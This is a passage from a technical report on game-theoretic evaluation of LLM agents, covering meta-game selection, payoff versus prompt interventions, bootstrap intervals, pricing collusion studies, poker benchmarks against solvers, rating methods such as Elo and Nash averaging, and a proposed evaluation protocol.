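Without a mechanism, selection removes the little cooperation there is. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of these games, and it lost its share of the population to models that defected. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection favours models that cooperate with each other. The last column has no entry for reputation because partners change every round, so the researchers couldn't assign payoffs to fixed combinations of models.

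An agent's success can change a lot as the population changes. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B was second-best when all the models were equally common and second-worst after selection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average payoff of only 0.56 under contracts at first, because it was sometimes too generous to models that defected. Its payoff rose to 0.80 once those models became rare.

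Repetition is less certain to be stable than the other two mechanisms. With the mediator above, delegating is at least as good as defecting whatever the other agent does, so adding a new agent can't make delegating the worse choice. Repetition relies on the threat of retaliation, and that threat depends on which agents are in the population. Everyone defecting also remains an equilibrium under all the mechanisms. The selection process started from one mix of six models, none of them built to exploit the others.

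### Changing the payoffs or changing the prompt

An analyst can use either the prompt or the payoffs to make agents take account of others. Shi, Frantz and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-augmented Empirical Game Theoretic Simulation for Social-Ecological Systems*, compared the two approaches in a model of the Amu Darya, a river in Central Asia. Each year, farmers along the river decide how many fields to irrigate. Water that upstream farmers take doesn't reach the farmers downstream or the lake where they all fish.

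The researchers simulated 100 years with four methods of choosing the farmers' actions:

1. Fixed rules, such as planting according to last year's water.
2. Generative agents, where an LLM plays each farmer.
3. An empirical game in which an LLM identifies the game and also picks the strategies.
4. An empirical game in which an expert corrects the LLM's version of the game and Gambit, the equilibrium software, solves it.

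All four used the same simulation of the river, crops and fish, but the fixed rules, the generative agents and the empirical games produced very different collective behaviour. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how the analyst models decisions. These differences alone don't show which method is closest to what real farmers would do.

Shi and colleagues also tried to make the farmers more or less selfish, using three LLMs with system prompts that described a rational, altruistic or balanced character. In the expert-guided game, they instead taxed the harm that farmers cause to others. The tax shaped behaviour more effectively than the prompts.

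This is probably because a tax has a definite size that the solver has to take into account. If irrigating one more field earns a farmer 5 and loses the others 7, a tax of 7 turns the gain into a loss of 2. The word "altruistic" doesn't specify how much weight an LLM should give to the others' loss. The comparison also somewhat favors the tax, since a solver responds to payoffs by design. Real farmers might respond to a tax less reliably.

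### Cells that depend on what the agents happened to do

In a meta-game between whole agents, the analyst decides how often each pair plays. When the strategies are single moves, the agents decide which ones to use, which makes the table less reliable. *Game of Phones* (Basta, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) simulated calls between a scammer who wants card details and a "baiter" who poses as a victim to waste the scammer's time. On every turn, an LLM picked one of ten tactics for each side, such as urgency for the scammer or delay for the baiter. The researchers ran 100 calls with each of three older models, GPT-4, Mixtral and DeepSeek.

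Each cell of the 10 × 10 table is the scammer's average score over the turns in which that pair of tactics occurred. Some pairs were far more common than others. With DeepSeek, the scammer chose reassurance 64% of the time and the baiter chose questioning 70% of the time. If the two sides chose independently, about 1,900 of the 4,200 turns would fall into the cell for that pair, and about 80 of the 100 cells would have roughly ten turns or fewer. Urgency paired with delay would be expected less than once.

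DeepSeek's scammer never used emotional manipulation, so the ten cells for that tactic have no average, and the value someone chooses for them can determine the equilibrium. The researchers report a game value of 0 for DeepSeek and interpret it as parity between the two sides. The 0 could also come from filling unused tactics with zeros, since a solver would return exactly 0 if the scammer's best option were a row without data.

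More calls would fill some of the gaps, but they wouldn't remove the effect of context. The scammer's score falls by 0.1 with every turn and rises as the victim reveals more. If the victim has revealed nothing, the score is 0.5 on turn 5 and −3.5 on turn 45. A tactic that the baiter uses mainly late in long calls therefore looks 4 points better than one used early, even if neither had any effect. A tactic used after the victim has revealed most of the card details looks bad because those details have already raised the scammer's score.

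Basta and colleagues found that the LLMs' choices of tactics were 29% to 80% closer to equilibrium than uniformly random choices. The reliability of this figure depends on that of the equilibrium, which they computed from the same calls. They acknowledge that a game tree would represent the sequence of moves better.

A better way to fill the table is to save a set of conversations at different stages, continue each one with every pair of tactics, and compare the final outcomes. Each cell then has the same number of observations from the same starting points. Another option is to treat the whole baiter as the strategy, as the bargaining and pricing studies do with their agents. The agent then has to handle context itself, and the payoff is the result of the entire call.

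### Bootstrap intervals for an equilibrium

Every cell in a simulated table has sampling error, and the bounds given earlier show how many games a given accuracy requires. They don't directly show how uncertain the equilibrium is. Bootstrapping, which Smithline and colleagues used for their estimates, does this by recomputing the equilibrium from resampled data:

1. For each cell with $m$ simulated games, draw $m$ of those games at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
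2. Compute the new averages and solve the new table.
3. Record the result of interest, such as an agent's share or regret.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times or more. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

The draws should be whole games, because rounds or turns within one game depend on each other.

Small errors in payoffs can cause large changes in shares. In the $10 example, suppose Flexible gets $b$ dollars against Stubborn and Stubborn gets the rest. Stubborn's equilibrium share is then $(5-b)/5$. If $b$ ranges from 1 to 3 across the resamples, the share ranges from 80% down to 40%.

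The equilibrium mix in the pricing table is just as sensitive. It is 33% A and 67% B with payoffs rounded to two decimals, while Luo and colleagues report 44% and 56% from the unrounded data. Yet the equilibrium profit is about 0.303 with either mix. The four agents outside the mix have regrets between 0.047 and 0.059, with margins of error of less than 0.01. These four therefore almost certainly do worse against the mix than A and B do, but the exact shares of A and B are much less certain.

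If a table has several equilibria, the solver may return different ones for different resamples. In the $10 example, Stubborn's share could jump between 0%, 60% and 100%, and an interval from 0% to 100% would be uninformative. The analyst should fix a rule for choosing among equilibria. For example, Luo and colleagues use the one that spreads probability most evenly. Reporting how often each agent survives also helps.

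Bootstrapping requires enough games to resample. Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models three times and relied on averages over many combinations. If an agent defects in 20% of games, there is a 51% chance that three games contain no defection. Every resample of those three games would then also show full cooperation, and the bootstrap interval would have zero width.

### Adding or replacing an agent

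No interval accounts for the effect of agents missing from the table. In the $10 example, if Flexible were the only agent, both companies would deploy it and earn 5. Adding Stubborn reduces this to 3.2 in the mixed equilibrium. Suppose there is also a third agent, Firm, which splits evenly with Flexible and with itself but refuses Stubborn's terms, so that Firm and Stubborn both get nothing. It is then an equilibrium for both companies to deploy Firm, and each earns 5 again.

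Luo and colleagues saw a similar change when they added one agent to a table of 13. The 13 agents used UCB, an algorithm that favours prices with high average profits or few trials. In equilibrium, two collusive versions each had half the weight. They then added a weak agent, a Q-learner that started from random values and that most others had dominated in an earlier table of Q-learners. In the new equilibrium, the Q-learner had 48% of the weight and a third UCB version had 50%. One of the original two fell to zero and the other kept about 1%.

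The six LLM agents in the pricing table came from 24 candidates, each combining one of two models, one of four practice histories and one of three hints. Luo and colleagues left out GPT-5 nano because it nearly always went straight to the competitive price, but they also left out six other versions of GPT-5 mini. Adding any of those six could change the equilibrium. A table of six agents has 21 pairs, counting each agent against itself, and needs about 84,000 model calls with 40 games of 50 rounds per pair. All 24 candidates would make 300 pairs and need 1.2 million calls.

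The table also depends on the rules of the underlying game. When both sellers had a cost of 1, Q-learning agents reached a collusive equilibrium. When one seller's cost fell to 0.8, the lower-cost seller did better by competing, and collusion did not persist.

New model versions make old tables obsolete. The prompt for agent F closely follows a 2024 study by Sara Fish and colleagues in which LLM agents colluded. F mostly did not collude, and Luo and colleagues couldn't repeat the original experiment because the older models were no longer available. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026) covers more than 5,000 negotiations with over 30 models. More capable agents increased the total value of deals but also took more from weaker opponents. Upgrading one agent can therefore change both its own payoffs and those of the agents it plays against.

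Before rebuilding the whole table, the analyst can test a new agent against only the surviving agents. In the pricing game, a new agent overturns the equilibrium mix of A and B if it earns more than 0.303 against that mix, and leaves it in place if it earns less. But this test can miss new equilibria. Both companies deploying Firm is an equilibrium, yet Firm would earn only 2 against the old mix of Flexible and Stubborn, less than the 3.2 that those agents earn. To find the new equilibrium, the analyst also has to test Firm against itself.

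## How to evaluate such agents

An agent that wins most of its games may still lose easily to an opponent it hasn't played. The measures below differ in how much of this risk they reveal.

| Measure | What it needs | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with an equilibrium action | A solved game | Ignores how often the agent picks each action |
| Distance to equilibrium probabilities | A solved game | Penalizes agents that play a different equilibrium |
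| Exact exploitability | The agent's probabilities at every decision point | Feasible only in small games |
| Winnings of a trained best responder | Many games against a frozen agent | Only a lower bound on exploitability |
| Results against a fixed population | A set of test opponents | Depends on who is in the set |
| Win rate or Elo | A pool of agents | Depends on who is in the pool |

The equilibrium in matching pennies uses both actions, so an agent that always plays Heads agrees with it in every round, in the sense that it picks an action the equilibrium also uses, but loses every round to an opponent who notices the pattern. Agreement can still be a useful proxy if someone checks it against real play. *PokerBench* (Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) scores models against solver answers in 11,000 poker situations, and higher-scoring models won more when they played lower-scoring ones.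 In *Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026), by contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 won the most chips over 1,000 hands but came fifth of seven on an average of nine skill scores. Seven models were too few to confirm or rule out an overall link between skill scores and chips.

Distance from a particular equilibrium has the opposite problem, because an unexploitable strategy can score badly. Kuhn poker has many equilibria, including one in which the first player never opens with a bet when holding the King and another in which the first player always does. These two strategies are as far apart as possible at that decision.

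Computing exploitability exactly avoids both errors, but it requires the agent's action probabilities at every information set. Kuhn poker has only 12 information sets, so sampling the agent 100 times at each takes 1,200 calls. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em is too large for this, with more than 10¹⁶⁴ nodes in its game tree. An agent that remembers earlier hands is even harder to evaluate, because its strategy changes as it plays.

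In larger games, researchers can freeze the agent and train an opponent against it. A perfect best responder would win at least as much as this opponent, provided the researchers measure the opponent's winnings on new games. In 30 recorded moves from a perfectly random rock-paper-scissors player, the best single reply will appear to win about 0.15 points per round purely by chance. Foster avoids this error by splitting the models' answers into two halves.

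### Beating every rival in the pool

An agent can rank first in a tournament and still be the most exploitable player in it. Suppose ten agents play rock-paper-scissors, where a win earns 1 point and a loss costs 1. Nine of them play Rock 40% of the time and Paper and Scissors 30% each. The tenth always plays Paper. It ranks first because it averages 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 points per round against each of the nine, who only break even against each other. But an opponent who always plays Scissors would win 1 point per round from it, ten times the most that any opponent could average against one of the other nine.

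If one of the nine switched to playing each action a third of the time, it would be unexploitable, but it would tie with everyone and finish behind Paper.

Elo ratings don't fix this. In the Bradley–Terry model, on which these ratings are based, agent $i$ beats agent $j$ with probability

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}.$$

If ties count as half a win, Paper scores 55% against each of the original nine, which puts it 35 points above them. The model also assumes that one number can describe an agent's strength. If a pool has one agent that always plays Rock, one that always plays Paper and one that always plays Scissors, all three get the same rating, so the ratings predict even matches although every match has a certain winner.

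*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) rated 39 models on ten games this way in November 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 424 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 361 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 356. The 63-point gap between the top two corresponds to an expected score of 59% for the leader. Playing fewer games between models whose order was already clear reduced the total number of games by 62% compared with a fixed schedule.

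Each game counts equally, and five of the ten are board games without hidden information. This mix affects the ranking because models have different strengths. In an earlier snapshot, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same overall rating, but Opus won their matches in four of the five board games, while Sol won at poker and bargaining. A suite with more poker would have put Sol clearly ahead.

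### The same models against each other and against a solver

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) includes a large poker tournament between language models. Ten models played two-player no-limit hold'em without tools, with 20,000 hands per pair and 900,000 in total. To reduce the effect of luck, each pair played every sequence of deals twice, with the seats and cards swapped. GPT-5.2 won 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands and was the only model with a winning record against every rival. The tournament doesn't measure how exploitable GPT-5.2 is, since none of its opponents trained specifically to beat it.

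A single weak player can affect the whole ranking. GPT-5 mini lost 94.9 big blinds per 100 hands, which raised its nine opponents' scores by an average of 10.5. Grok 4 finished third with +27.1, but it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents, including GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90% of their matches.

Three of these models also played against GTO Wizard AI, a commercial poker program that approximates an equilibrium. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. The table shows big blinds won per 100 hands.

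| Model | Against nine other LLMs | Against GTO Wizard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | −60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | −22.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 | −30.1 |

Grok 4 drops from first of the three against LLMs to last against a solver. One plausible reason is its aggression, which may work better against LLMs. It answered an opening raise with another raise 57% of the time, far more than any other model. But the conditions also differed. Players in the LLM tournament had half as many chips, could see up to 99 earlier hands including the opponent's cards, and had instructions to exploit weaknesses.

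### How large the gap to solver play is

In the GTO Wizard benchmark, each model played 5,000 hands without tools or memory of earlier hands. The prompt gave the state of the game and identified the opponent as a solver. The raw result is what the model won or lost, and the adjusted result removes much of the luck. Both are in big blinds per 100 hands.

| Agent | Adjusted result | Standard error | Raw result | Cost per hand |
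| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −16.0 | 3.0 | −26.3 | $0.21 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −17.8 | 3.7 | +29.1 | $0.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 4.4 | +20.9 | $0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | 2.3 | −30.4 | $0.01 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 | 7.7 | −85.7 | $0.12 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 13.1 | −173.1 | $0.08 |
| Always fold | −64.6 | 1.7 | −63.1 | – |
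| Random play | −284.9 | 15.1 | −301.7 | – |

By the raw results, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 beat the solver. The adjustment turns both into clear losses. It uses AIVAT, a method that Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) introduced in *AIVAT*. Whenever chance decides something, such as which card comes next, AIVAT compares the estimated value $v$ of what happened with the average over everything that could have happened:

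$$\text{adjusted result} = \text{winnings} - \sum_{\text{chance events}} \Big[ v(\text{outcome}) - \sum_{o} P(o)\, v(o) \Big].$$

Suppose a strong hand is worth an estimated 2 big blinds and comes up a third of the time, while a weak hand is worth an estimated −1, so the average is zero. If an agent gets the strong hand and wins 3, the adjusted result is 3 − 2 = 1. The correction averages out to zero even if the estimates are wrong, so bad estimates add noise but no bias. The solver's own random choices count as chance events too, because the researchers know their probabilities. AIVAT cuts the standard error here to about a third, a reduction that would otherwise take about ten times as many hands.

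Five thousand hands are too few to tell the top three models apart. GPT-5.3 is 4.4 big blinds ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, and the standard error of that difference is 5.3. Halving the standard error for GPT-5.3 would take 20,000 hands and cost about $4,200.

Grok 4 did no better than the agent that always folds. GPT-5.3 lost far less, but its loss of 16 big blinds per 100 hands is still large, since strong professionals typically win only about 5. It also made some basic errors, such as confusing two cards of the same suit with two of different suits in about 2% of hands.

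An agent's loss to the solver is a lower bound on how much a best responder could win from it. As in the pennies game, breaking even would not prove that an agent plays an equilibrium strategy, because GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt. Provost and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark detects actions that lose value against an equilibrium player, but not good actions played at the wrong frequency. The models probably make many such frequency mistakes. For example, when GPT-5.3 re-raised before the first shared cards were dealt, it nearly always had one of the best hands, so an observant opponent could fold.

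### Adding expert rules

*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested how much better LLMs play with written advice. An ordinary program classifies the hand, the shared cards and the betting so far, and retrieves matching advice by experienced players. It also gives each hand a budget for betting and calling, and every bet uses up some of it. For example, a player holding a pair with the highest card on the table can usually bet in two rounds and call in all three. The LLM then chooses from the few actions that remain. No solver runs during play, but the rules draw on what the experts learned from solvers.

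Each agent played at least 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, again with AIVAT. The table converts the results to big blinds per 100 hands and gives one standard error.

| Model | Default prompt | With PokerSkill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, extra high reasoning | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | −8.0 ± 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 |
| No LLM, first action the rules allow | – | −13.2 ± 1.9 |

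The rules alone (last row) did as well as GPT-5.5 with the default prompt, so much of the improvement comes from the rules. Adding GPT-5.5 to the rules gained another 7.5 big blinds (2.6 standard errors). For the two Claude models, the gain over the rules alone is too small to distinguish from noise. Without this baseline, readers could easily have credited the LLMs with all of the improvement.

All three combinations lost less than Slumbot, which won the last annual computer poker competition in 2018 and lost 19.4 ± 4.1 to GTO Wizard AI in 2022. The comparison is indirect because PokerSkill and Slumbot never played each other. These results also predate the models that led the November 2026 ranking.

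### Scoring every decision

Total winnings don't show which decisions were bad or why. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, November 2026) scored each decision separately. It tested three small open models, Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, on five small games that CFR+ can solve almost exactly. The models, which had no tools, played ten runs of 1,000 hands against each opponent in each game, making about 1.2 million decisions in total. The study used no variance reduction and estimated uncertainty from the differences between runs.

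At every decision, the model chose an action and, in a separate call, estimated how likely the opponent was to hold each possible hand. The researchers compared these estimates with the correct probabilities for an opponent who plays the CFR+ strategy. They also checked whether the action was a best response given the model's estimates.

For example, suppose the second player in Kuhn poker holds the Queen and the first player bets. In the equilibria where the first player sometimes bets, that player bets with the King three times as often as with the Jack, so the correct belief is 75% King and 25% Jack. A model that answers 50% for each is off by 0.25 in total variation distance. If it then folds, its action is also inconsistent with its stated belief, because calling is the best response to a 50% chance of a Jack.

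The models' stated beliefs were off by 0.25 to 0.29 on average. A player who assumed all hands were equally likely would have been off by about 0.35, but one who started from the correct odds and never updated them would have been off by only about 0.2. The models' actions were best responses to their stated beliefs 39% to 53% of the time, compared with about 37% for random actions. A consistency score means little without this chance level, which ranges from 12% in Liar's Dice to 50% in Kuhn poker.

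We can't infer anything about a model's beliefs from its actions if it acts the same way in every situation. A model that always bets, for example, will sometimes match its stated belief by accident. At temperature zero, the models' actions never varied with the situation in 10 of the 38 combinations of model, game and opponent where the CFR+ strategy's actions did. Kingston and colleagues therefore withheld belief scores when neither the action nor the belief responded to the situation, and when they had too little data to check. Raising the temperature to 0.2 reduced the number of combinations with a constant action from 16 of 46 to 5, so part of this rigidity came from the temperature setting.

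The method has two further limits. CFR+ gives only one equilibrium, so a model can lose points for playing a different one or for correctly exploiting an opponent who always bets. The prompt about beliefs also described an unexploitable opponent while the prompt about actions didn't, which may explain some of the inconsistency.

### Ranking agents at an equilibrium

Average scores in a pool depend on how many similar agents are in it. Suppose a pool has one Rock, one Paper and one Scissors player, who all average zero. If someone enters a copy of Rock, Paper beats two opponents and rises to first place, while Scissors falls to last.

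Nash averaging, which David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2018, avoids this by treating the ranking itself as a game. Two players each pick an agent from the pool, and the payoff is the agents' average result against each other. If the equilibrium of this meta-game picks agent $j$ with probability $p_j$, and $A_{ij}$ is agent $i$'s average result against $j$, then agent $i$'s rating is

$$r_i = \sum_j p_j A_{ij}.$$

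With the extra copy of Rock, the equilibrium still gives Rock a third of the weight, now split between two copies. All the agents keep a rating of zero.

Copies can still distort ratings when there are several equilibria. Suppose agents A and B tie with each other, and agent C loses by 1 to A and by 3 to B. Any mix of A and B is an equilibrium. Nash averaging uses the one that spreads probability most evenly, which is half A and half B, so C's rating is −2. If someone enters a copy of B, the most even mix gives A, B and the copy a third each, and C's rating drops to −2.33.

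The problem is worse for chatbots, where the result also depends on the question. *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) examines rankings based on questions that users submit. If 90 questions are about coding and 10 about law, a model that wins only the coding questions gets an Elo rating 382 points above one that wins only the law questions. In simulations where developers kept adding models with the highest possible Elo, the models increasingly specialized in whatever skill was overrepresented in the questions.

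Their alternative is a game with three players. Two of them, the king and the rebel, each pick a model, and the third picks a question. The third player gets a higher payoff if the question separates the two models. The king gets a higher payoff if its model gives the better answer. The rebel tries to pick a model that beats the king's and gets its lowest payoff for picking the same one. This game isn't zero-sum and can have many unrelated equilibria, so the researchers choose one by starting from very noisy play, gradually reducing the noise, and following the quantal response equilibrium to its limit. They also replace the usual measure of evenness with one that counts copies as a single option. A model's rating is how much the king would gain by switching to it, so models that the king uses at equilibrium get zero and the others get zero or less.

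In the simulations, models that maximized this rating kept a wider range of skills. The ranking of real models is less reliable because one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, judged all the answers and may rate its own too highly.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used this approach for Werewolf, an eight-player game of hidden roles in which a model's win rate depends partly on the roles it is assigned. Gemini 3 Pro received the highest rating over about 31,000 games. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* lists the equilibrium rating next to the average cost per game.

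An equilibrium rating fixes the problem of copies, but it doesn't account for opponents missing from the pool. In the pool of nine Rock-heavy players and one Paper player, the equilibrium puts all its weight on Paper, so Paper again ranks first even though it is just as easy to exploit.

### Fitted parameters and moves that nobody made

Some researchers summarize an agent's rationality with the precision parameter of a quantal response model (β earlier in this report, but often written λ). Because λ multiplies the payoffs, its value depends on their units. A λ of 0.8 for payoffs in dollars becomes 0.008 for the same payoffs in cents.

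Sampling temperature causes a similar problem. If a model's scores for its actions are proportional to their payoffs, then sampling at temperature $T$ divides λ by $T$, so halving the temperature would double the model's apparent rationality. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, suggest correcting for units by multiplying λ by the average payoff range. They couldn't correct for temperature, because they collected their main data at a single setting and their test of other settings was too small.

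They mostly audit their own work. They released the first version in March 2026 and later checked it against the transcripts of 1,855 games between seven models. In one of the games, each player gets a secret number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one. Challenging a false claim earns 4 points and challenging a true one loses 2, so a challenge breaks even on average when a third of claims are false.

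The first version reported that the models' bluffing converged to within 4% of the equilibrium rate, which it gave as 34% of hands with a number of 3 or less, but an exact solution of the game gave two thirds. The apparent convergence came largely from missing answers. Some reasoning models reached the 1,024-token limit before answering, so the software recorded a default claim of 1, which is never a bluff. This happened in 1,274 of Kimi K2's 1,280 turns. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the default was to defect, so Kimi K2 appeared to play shrewdly when it had mostly failed to answer.

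With only valid answers, a fixed bluffing rate for each model predicted new choices at least as well as any equilibrium or quantal response model. Even that rate depended on the prompt. GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8% of the time when the prompt told a story and about 66% when it gave only the rules, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed near 59%. (The first version had reported no bluffing at all without the story, because of another software error.)

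### A protocol for new evaluations

GAMA-Bench, which Jen-tse Huang and colleagues released in 2024, was an early attempt at a general benchmark. Ten copies of a model played eight classic games together, such as guessing two thirds of the average, and received scores from 0 to 100. Researchers could vary the games' parameters to make memorized answers less useful. But the models played only against copies of themselves, so the benchmark didn't measure how they fare against different opponents, including those that look for patterns to exploit. Averaging scores over eight games also combines skills that may be largely unrelated.

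The following protocol is a better test and is practical today. It is for games with a payoff table, though most of it also works for small game trees.

1. Generate new games with random payoffs and neutral names for the players and actions. Solve them in advance, and include enough games where equal probabilities and the best pure strategy both do badly.
2. Name the equilibrium concept. For a single decision, this is usually the Nash equilibrium of one round. For repeated play, say whether the players know when the game ends, and don't count cooperation as an error if it can be an equilibrium.
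3. Rotate the action labels and the order in which the prompt lists them. In a few games, also multiply all payoffs by ten, which shouldn't change the equilibrium.
4. Ask for the model's probabilities in one conversation and for an action in another. If the stated probabilities are wrong, the model chose the wrong mix. If they are right but its actions don't follow them, it needs a randomizer.
5. Repeat every prompt in new conversations. With 50 answers to each of eight versions, the average frequency of an action has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, and each version's has one of about 14.
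6. Compute exploitability for each version separately, because a model that always picks the first-listed action can look random on average. Choose the best response on half of the answers and measure its winnings on the other half.
7. Run the same games with a solver, equal probabilities, the best pure strategy and a rule that always picks the first action. In larger games, add the best available hand-written rules.
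8. Count empty and invalid answers separately and never replace them with a default move. Report the exact model, date, prompt, reasoning setting, temperature and token limit.
9. Test the model without tools, with a randomizer and with a solver, and report the results separately.
10. Report the cost per decision. In the ranking of 39 models, Gemini 4 Carbon cost about 28 cents per turn and Gemini 4 Argon about 7 cents, after adjusting for differences between games. For 20 games with two roles, eight versions and 50 answers, the action test takes 16,000 calls, or $160 at one cent each.
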